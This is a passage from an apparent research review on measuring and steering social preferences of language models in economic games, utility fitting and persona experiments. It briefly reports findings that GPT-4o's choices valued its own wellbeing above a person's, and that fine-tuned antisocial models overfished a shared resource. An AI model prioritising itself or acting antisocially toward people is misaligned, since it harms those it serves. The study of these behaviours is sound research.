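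Manning and Horton therefore built control agents from traits that shouldn't matter. Some were historical figures, some had Myers-Briggs personality types, and some were told to pick particular numbers. The agents played a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus. The best request depends on how far ahead the other player is thinking, so the prompts for the theory-based agents described different depths of strategic reasoning.

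After fitting, some control agents matched human choices in one version of the game but failed in others, while the theory-based agents kept predicting well. In four new games with requests from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, the theory-based agents' prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than GPT-4o's with no added instructions. The control agents often did no better than plain GPT-4o, and sometimes did worse.

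Manning and Horton then defined a set of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 of them at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the theory-based agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic equilibrium did. Because the games were a random sample, the results are evidence about the whole set, not just about a few games that happened to suit the agents.

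These experiments test strategic reasoning, so they don't show that social preferences transfer equally well. But a researcher could use their method to test Horton and colleagues' mixture, by fitting three irrelevant personas to the same six dictator games and using them to predict the two-stage games. If the irrelevant personas also halved the error, the content of the original personas would explain little of the improvement.

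The new games also need payoffs that lead players with different preferences to choose differently. Manning and Horton explain their approach with an imagined public goods game in which three players have $5 each, and all contributions are tripled and divided equally. A player who contributes a dollar gets a dollar back, so even a self-interested player has no reason to refuse. If contributions were doubled instead, each dollar would cost the contributor 33 cents.

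### Social value orientation in the centipede game

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of someone's social preferences helps a model predict that person's choices in a different kind of game. Social value orientation measures how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs relative to their own, based on a series of choices about dividing resources, and higher scores are more prosocial. The researchers already had scores for people who had played the centipede game, and they gave profiles based on these scores to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

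In the centipede game, players A and B take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever stops the game gets 75% of the pot and the other gets 25%. B makes the sixth and last decision, where stopping pays B 180 and A 60. If B passes, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" version and equal shares in the "fair-end" version.

If both players are selfish and expect each other to be selfish, A stops at the first step, taking 30 and leaving B with 10. B would stop at the last step, so A does better by stopping at the fifth and getting 150 instead of 60. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step. Passing therefore requires either some concern for the other player or hope that the other will pass too.

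The researchers compared each model's probability of stopping at each step with that of the human players. The error is the average difference between the two probabilities, from 0 to 1. They then combined each model's answers under the different profiles, weighting each profile by how common it was among the players.

| | Zero-end | Fair-end |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without profiles | 0.32 | 0.46 |
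| Average error with profiles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction per model | 25% | 36% |
| Models closer to people than a random player | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The random player stops with 50% probability at every step. Even with the profiles, only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini came closer to human behaviour than the random player did in the zero-end game.

The comparison with the random player is harsh because the error measure can favor varied answers over a constant one. Suppose 30% of people stop at some step. The random player, which stops half the time, is off by 20 points, while a model that always passes, as most people do, is off by 30. Without profiles, most of the models gave nearly the same answer every time, which greatly increased their error. A model that does worse than the random player is a poor substitute for a human sample, but that doesn't show that the profiles had no effect.

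Saponara and colleagues have good evidence that the profiles did more than make the answers more varied. Across the models, a more prosocial profile made stopping less likely at every step except the last step of the zero-end game, where it made stopping slightly more likely. Passing at that step leaves both players with nothing. A model that had merely associated "prosocial" with passing would have passed there too, so the result suggests that the models were taking the payoffs into account.

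A close match with people doesn't show that a model understands the game. With profiles, GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest error in the fair-end version, about 0.1. But it was one of three models that passed the original experiment's comprehension test less than 23% of the time, while most of the others passed more than 97%. Testing irrelevant profiles, like those Manning and Horton used, would help show how much of its improvement came from the preferences described.

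### Looking for a job

Cook and colleagues tested steering on a decision with no second player. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a fixed benefit and a job offer at a random wage each day. A worker who accepts an offer earns that wage every day from then on, with a small chance of dying each day. A patient worker holds out for a better wage, so the lowest wage the model accepts shows how much it values future income. The researchers express this as a discount factor. At 0.8, a dollar tomorrow is worth 80 cents today, and a dollar in ten days is worth about 11 cents.

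Steering was less reliable here than in the dictator game. Biographical personas explained between 1% and 6% of the variation in the models' decisions. Even Gemma 3, whose dictator offers had depended heavily on its persona, hardly responded. Vectors for patience and risk tolerance worked on only some models. The risk vector could move Phi 4 across a wide range of discount factors, up to about 0.85, but it didn't move Gemma 3 at any strength.

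None of these vectors represented fairness or concern for others, so this doesn't test whether a social preference transfers. Cook and colleagues did test that with their fairness vector, which they built on the currency-trading story, and it shifted offers in the plain dictator game. Its effect was smaller in the trading story, probably because most models already offered close to nothing there. A vector can therefore look stronger in a new task than in the one it came from just because the new task leaves more room for change.

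Cook and colleagues suggest that steering becomes harder as tasks become more complex. That may be true, but the job-search prompt also gives the model the objective of maximising its lifetime income, while the first-person dictator prompt states no such goal. Under that objective, the only reason to discount future income is the chance of dying. A low discount factor could then come from a failure to calculate the best policy, and a vector for patience would work against an explicit instruction.

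The measurements are also unstable. Describing the decision as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimated discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Even when the description stayed the same, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for nearly every model, so one run with steering and one without could easily differ by that much.

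The task has a built-in placebo. A worker should never accept a wage below the daily benefit, however patient they are, because staying unemployed pays more. Nearly all of the models sometimes accepted such a wage. If steering makes this mistake more common, a change in the discount factor may reflect worse decisions rather than a change in patience. In tests of a social preference, the whole task could serve as a placebo, since there is no obvious reason for a fairness vector to change which jobs a model accepts.

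### Negotiation, advice and work as an agent

None of these experiments tested whether a preference steered in a dictator game carries over to a negotiation, a conversation with someone seeking advice, or a longer task that a model carries out alone. Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned models did answer questions about cars and also set prices, but their answers often didn't match the preference used to train them. These experiments therefore give little support to the claim that such a preference will guide how a model behaves when people use it for work.

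A negotiation would be a practical next step because its payoffs are easy to define. Suppose the model sells an item that cost it 40 to a buyer who values it at 100, and both sides know these figures. Any sale creates a total gain of 60, and the price determines how the two sides split it. A self-interested seller pushes the price towards 100, while a difference-averse seller aims for 70, where each side gains 30. A seller who maximises the total accepts any price that secures the sale. A competitive seller also pushes for 100, but should walk away from any price below 70 because the buyer would then gain more. As a placebo, the two sides could also negotiate a delivery date. Both would prefer the same date, so steering should not change their choice.

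Advice is harder to test because the adviser has no payoff of its own. "Self-interest" could mean serving the client at everyone else's expense, or steering the client towards whatever benefits the company that runs the model. The same ambiguity arises when a model acts on someone's behalf, so the researcher has to specify whose payoffs count before running the test.

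## What steered choices show about values in models

Suppose a model steered towards fairness gives away half of $100 every time and also settles on an even price when it negotiates. The model may have acquired a value, or its choices may have a much shallower cause. A value here means a lasting tendency to favour certain outcomes in many kinds of situation, even when that means giving something up. This definition leaves open whether a model feels or wants anything.

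### Four readings of a steered choice

A steered model that chooses an even split may be obeying an instruction, playing a character, following a default that training has shifted, or acting on a value. All four would lead to the same choice in the original game, so a researcher has to change the conditions to tell them apart.

| Reading | Prompt removed | Prompt contradicted | Higher price | No mention of fairness or gain |
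|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction | The effect ends at once | The instruction with more authority, or the later one, wins | No change unless the instruction sets a limit | No change unless the instruction clearly applies |
| Plays a character | The effect ends, perhaps slowly if earlier replies remain in view | The model responds as the character would, so a miser may refuse to share | Choices change as that person's would | Tone and unrelated choices also fit the character |
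| Follows a shifted default | The effect remains | The new instruction usually wins | The learned answer mostly repeats | The effect fades as situations look less like the training examples |
| Acts on a value | The effect remains | The model may comply, but returns to the value wherever the instruction leaves room | The model gives way at a similar price in different tasks | The model still favours the same outcomes |

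In the price test, a model told to care only about the total should give up 500 so that the other player gains 501. A model playing a generous person might give up 100 so that the other player gains 400, but would probably refuse to give up 500 for 501. A model that holds a value should also have a limit, roughly the same one in a dictator game and a negotiation, unless the value leaves no room for self-interest. A model that truly valued only the total would also give up 500, so the test couldn't distinguish it from a model obeying an instruction.

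Obedience best explains the effect of rule prompts, since changing one sentence switched GPT-4o from maximising its own payoff to maximising the total payoff. The behaviour of Lu and colleagues' self-interested model looks more like a shifted default, because the model kept cooperating as first mover when defecting would have earned almost twice as much. Kumar and colleagues' antisocial models are harder to classify. Their training documents contained no games, yet the models overfished a shared stock and also became suspicious of harmless requests. A character or a value could explain such a broad change better than a learned answer.

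Steering vectors don't fit neatly into any row. The model has no instruction to obey, but the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. The closest description is probably that the model is playing a character without a prompt, since most of these vectors come from text that a model wrote in character.

The difference between a shifted default and a value is one of degree. A trained default that passed every test in the bottom row would be a value in the sense defined above.

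### Labels for regularities

Leng and Yuan avoid attributing values to models. They use terms such as "self-interest" and "reciprocity" as metaphors for statistical regularities that models learn in training. They argue that a language model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution and has no emotions, consciousness or motivation of its own. They start from a psychological theory in which people act on beliefs, desires and intentions, and replace these with things a researcher can find in a transcript. In their framework, a model's "values" are those its written reasoning mentions. They accept that training may also have produced internalised values that don't depend on the prompt, and that these may differ from the stated ones.

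A self-interest score of 0.6 describes a set of choices, whatever produced them, so it is sensible to report results in those terms. But the fact that a model generates text from probabilities doesn't settle whether it has values. A chess program only computes moves, yet we can still predict its play in thousands of new positions by assuming that it protects its king. A model might tend to write "50" after "$100", or it might tend to favour equal outcomes in negotiations, budgets and job offers. Both are statistical regularities, but the second would be much closer to a value. Only tests on new decisions can show which of them a model has.

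### Measuring a model's own orientation

Saponara and colleagues argue that a model can make choices that fit a description of someone's preferences without having stable preferences itself. As part of their evidence, they gave the models a standard test of social value orientation with no profile to follow.

The test has six items, each with nine ways to allocate points between oneself and another person. The score is an angle calculated from the average allocations:

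angle = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

Scores below about −12° count as competitive, those from −12° to 22° as individualistic, those from 22° to 57° as cooperative, and anything higher as altruistic. We can use the published items to calculate what a player who follows a single rule would score.

| Rule | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Get as far ahead as possible | −16° | Competitive |
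| Maximise own payoff | −8° to 8° | Individualistic |
| Minimise the gap | 37° | Cooperative |
| Maximise the total | 41° or 49° | Cooperative |

The ranges come from ties. In one item, for example, all nine options pay the chooser 85, so a self-interested player could pick any of them. The test separates competitiveness and self-interest from concern for others, but it puts difference aversion and social welfare in the same category, so steering a model from one of these two to the other might show hardly any change.

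Saponara and colleagues varied the model's role and the order of the nine options. The model either chose as a participant or acted as an expert predicting what a participant would choose. Scores were higher on average when the model predicted someone else's choice. Most models moved only a little, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial. Reversing the options lowered the average score. Scores fell for Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano but rose for GPT-5.4.

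The order effect is the better evidence of instability, because the allocations were identical. Predicting another person's choice differs from making one's own, and a selfish person could reasonably expect others to be more generous.

The models' scores also showed no overall relationship with how they played the centipede game without profiles. This is weak evidence, because a moderate relationship would be easy to miss with only eight models. Passing in that game also depends on what a player expects the other player to do, which the test doesn't measure. The models' unsteered play was fairly stable across prompt types, so at least some of their behavior depended little on wording.

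Giving models more prosocial profiles generally made them more cooperative. But the prompt that asked a model to choose for itself also described the profile as reflecting the model's preferences and required it to act accordingly. The results could therefore reflect obedience or playing a character, as Saponara and colleagues' argument implies, and they provide little evidence about whether an unsteered model has values of its own.

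### Causes inside the model

Zhang and colleagues changed how much Llama gave by swapping internal features between a generous and a selfish prompt, so those features help cause the choice. But every choice a model makes has internal causes, even when the model is obeying an instruction or copying a number. A model that only turned the adjective "generous" into a large number would still have features that carry the adjective's effect, and replacing them would change the answer.

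The features come from two prompts that differ in one word, so swapping them may well amount to changing that word after the model has read it. The steering vector is stronger evidence because it worked without a persona, but it comes from the same contrast between prompts.

A readable label also isn't enough to show how a feature affects a model's decision. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of the features they classified by sentiment promote negative words such as "hate" or "sad". They suggest that giving may therefore have more to do with avoiding something like guilt than with moral satisfaction. However, changing the sentiment features had little effect on giving, so the negative features don't seem to drive the decision. Changing the features associated with words such as "zero" and "split" had a substantial effect. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the features may capture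 only part of the process.

A researcher who claims that a feature is part of a value would need to show that it affects the model's choices when the prompt contains no persona and doesn't ask for a division of money. Suppose an unsteered model is writing a delivery schedule that can overload one driver or spread the work evenly. If suppressing the feature made the model overload the driver without making the schedule worse in other ways, the feature would be acting more like a value.

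### Do stated reasons cause the choice?

Models that reason in writing before choosing often name a value. Leng and Yuan tested whether these stated values predict the models' decisions. GPT-4o labelled each sentence of the reasoning as expressing a value, such as fairness or self-interest, or as only restating the instructions. A research assistant checked a random sample of 100 labelled passages.

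They then trained a separate program to predict each choice from the values mentioned and the payoffs. To make the test harder, they kept all repetitions of the same payoffs together in either the training or the test data. In the basic dictator game, accuracy ranged from 83% for the largest LLaMA 2 to 98% for GPT-4.

These figures don't show how much the stated values contribute, because the program also received the payoffs. If GPT-4 always chose the larger total, the payoffs alone would predict every decision. To measure the contribution of the stated values, Leng and Yuan would also have needed to report the accuracy without them.

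Their second analysis avoids this problem by comparing repeated answers to the same prompt. The payoffs are then identical, so they can't explain why one answer is more generous than another. The table shows how the probability of choosing the option that was better for the partner changed when the reasoning mentioned each value.

| Value mentioned | Change in percentage points | Models |
|---|---|---|
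| Social welfare | About +30 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, both LLaMA 3 models |
| Social welfare | About +16 | Mistral 7B |
| Self-interest | −15 to −25 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Self-interest | About −20 | LLaMA 3 70B, Mistral 7B |
| Competition | −21 to −25 | Three LLaMA models, Mistral 7B |

Leng and Yuan consider these effects causal. They argue that when the prompt is fixed, the reasoning varies only because of the random draws that produce the text. This argument has some merit, since the model computes its answer from everything written so far, including its own reasoning. But the draws that change whether the model mentions social welfare also change other parts of the text. An early word may make the generous option more likely and lead the model to write both a sentence about social welfare and the generous answer. In that case, the sentence would predict the choice without causing it.

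A model may also reveal its decision in its reasoning before giving its official answer. In 200 runs, GPT-4 chose between the same two splits: 800 for itself and 400 for its partner, or 600 for itself and 800 for its partner. Leng and Yuan found that the last value mentioned in its reasoning was especially closely tied to the choice. We would expect this if the value determined the choice, but also if the model had already settled on an option and was justifying it.

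A better test would be to edit the model's reasoning before it answers, replacing "this gives us the larger total" with "this gives me more", and then let it continue. The stated reason matters if the choice changes, and was probably a justification if it doesn't. The edit must leave the calculations and any stated decision unchanged, or it will test several things at once.

A reason can pass this test without being one of the model's values, because a model that plays a generous character may write generous reasons and then follow them.

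### Can one utility function explain the choices?

Another approach is to check whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. If they are, a researcher can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the model generally chooses the outcome with the higher utility.

In an early study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues tested GPT's decisions about risk, time, food and sharing money. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reuses their task and describes the sharing version. In each of 25 rounds, the model divides 100 points between itself and another player, and each player's exchange rate changes between rounds.

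A model's choices could contradict each other across two rounds in which it divides 100 points with a partner. In one round, a point is worth 2 to the model or 1 to the partner, and the model gives everything away. It gets 0 and the partner gets 100, although an even split of the points would have given the model 100 and the partner 50. In the other round, a point is worth 1 to the model or 2 to the partner, and the model keeps everything. It gets 100 and the partner gets 0, although an even split would have given the model 50 and the partner 100. If more money for either player is always better, no utility function can explain both choices.

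The consistency score measures how far a researcher would have to shrink the budgets to remove all such contradictions. The example scores 0.5, and a player without contradictions scores 1. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four areas. Chen and colleagues found GPT more consistent than people, though some changes of wording made it less consistent.

A high score is compatible with all four readings. A script that always keeps everything scores a perfect 1, and so does one that always gives away 50 points, whatever they are worth. An even division of the points always gives the largest product of the two players' payoffs, so the second script makes exactly the same choices as a player who maximises that product. The test therefore can't distinguish concern for the other player from a habit of writing "50".

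*Revealed Rationality* also describes 2025 work by Wen in which giving models professional personas, such as "economist", made their choices substantially less consistent. A researcher who steers with a persona should therefore check whether the choices are still consistent, as well as whether they moved in the intended direction.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision. It also questions whether a prompt can serve as a budget, though this seems less of a problem when the prompt states a budget of 100 points.

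### The claim that values emerge

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a much stronger claim. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They then fitted a utility function with random noise to the answers:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

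Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The more closely the formula predicts the choices, the more the model behaves as if it had a single noisy ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit the choices of larger models better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. They conclude that value systems have emerged in the models in a meaningful sense.

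Their results make it hard to dismiss models' preferences as random answers, but are weaker evidence that one value governs different kinds of decision. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which Mazeika and colleagues call a degree of selfishness. Yet GPT-4o gave close to half in Polachek and colleagues' dictator games, even though the prompt pointed out that it would profit by giving less. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because wellbeing and money are different things, but someone who knew only one of them would not have predicted the other.

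The method can also hide instability. Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair of options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) separates coherence about economic content from the ability to ignore economically irrelevant features. It points out that a language model answering with a single token chooses by exactly the same rule as a standard economic model of noisy utility maximisation. Every option on a single menu therefore gets a utility score automatically, and the informative test is whether those scores stay the same when only the labels or the order change.

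### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute that a model's preferences follow a single ranking. They had seven open models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task.

The test is stricter than counting cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. A result of 65% breaks this rule without creating a cycle. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations were larger than expected from a single ranking with noise. They persisted even with the wording and option order held fixed.

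They then fitted a mixture of rankings, as if the model's choices followed different rankings on different occasions. On the moral dilemmas, fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings, the human data took 2.6, and Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one. But Gemma's choices on jokes took about three.

This refutes Mazeika and colleagues less directly than it appears to. The rule holds if every item has the same amount of noise, but they let the noise differ, so a single ranking can break the rule. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.6 and 0.8. Under their formula, A beats B 56% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time.

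Neither version of the single-ranking model can explain full cycles, however, because even unequal noise can't reverse which of two outcomes a language model usually chooses. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Several rankings don't necessarily mean several values, though. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took about 4.9 rankings, even though there is only one correct order. Patchy knowledge seems a likelier explanation than conflicting perspectives, and something similar could happen with moral questions. The exact number is also uncertain, because the method became less reliable at five rankings in simulated data. Chawla and colleagues say that models behave as if they had several rankings, but make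 no claim about the mechanism.

Their work still gives reason to be careful when averaging dictator-game choices. The average may match none of the model's answers, as with Ma's Llama, which gave either nothing or half.

### Preferring an outcome and working for it

A value should affect more than a model's answer to "which do you prefer?" In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work when that work leads to an outcome they rank highly.

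They first repeated the earlier method with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Winning would fund an outcome near the top of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Other models judged the texts without being told which version each came from.

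Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected quality. Their comparisons line up roughly with the four readings.

| Comparison | How often the first version won | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Urged to do well, or not | 76.8% | Obeys an instruction |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" | 61.2% | Plays a character |
| Winning funds a harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% | Follows a trained default |
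| Winning funds a high-ranked outcome, or a low-ranked one | 51.2% | Acts on a value |

The result for the models' own rankings is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could write better, since they did when urged to. What winning would fund also affected their work, which got worse when the cause was harmful.

This is the best evidence here that a consistent ranking can exist without motivating anything else, but it isn't conclusive. A person may prefer one charity to another and still write equally good essays for both. The harmful causes could also have triggered a real value against causing harm, although Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that models had probably learned to avoid in training.

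Researchers could adapt the design to steered social preferences. After steering a model towards difference aversion, they could ask it to write essays whose success pays two strangers either 500 each or 900 and 100. If only the steered model wrote better essays when the strangers would be paid equally, the effect of steering would go well beyond choosing equal payoffs when asked.

### When the model has nothing to lose

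All of these experiments face the objection that the model has no money at stake. A person who gives away $50 loses money they could have spent, while a model that gives away 50 points only produces one number instead of another. On this view, a dictator game can't measure a model's willingness to make sacrifices, because the model gives up nothing. Raising the stated price doesn't help, since the higher price is also just a number.

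The objection is right about sacrifice, because hypothetical choices can show how a model weighs stated payoffs but not whether it would give up anything that matters to it. Researchers can partly address this by making the preference compete with the model's assigned task. For example, a model told to sell as many tickets as possible might have to accept fewer sales to treat two customers equally. It would then be doing worse at its task, which training may have given it a strong tendency to avoid. Even so, researchers would be measuring one tendency against another, without proof that either is a value.

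The usual reply is that a model's behaviour in deployment matters whatever causes it. Leng and Yuan simulated a customer-service chatbot that decides how much free service to offer after a 24-hour outage. GPT-4 offered substantially more to customers who had praised the company or shared a connection with it. In another test, GPT-4 set lower commission rates for social-media influencers with a poor reputation among other brands, while the largest LLaMA 3 set higher ones. In a real deployment, the customers and influencers would gain or lose money even though the model had nothing at stake.

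This reply is convincing for someone deciding whether to use the chatbot. The four readings still matter, though, because nobody can test every situation in advance. If the chatbot treats customers equally because of an instruction in its prompt, a manager who shortens the prompt could remove that behaviour without noticing. If the behaviour comes from training on refund cases, it may survive the shorter prompt but disappear when the chatbot starts handling job applications.
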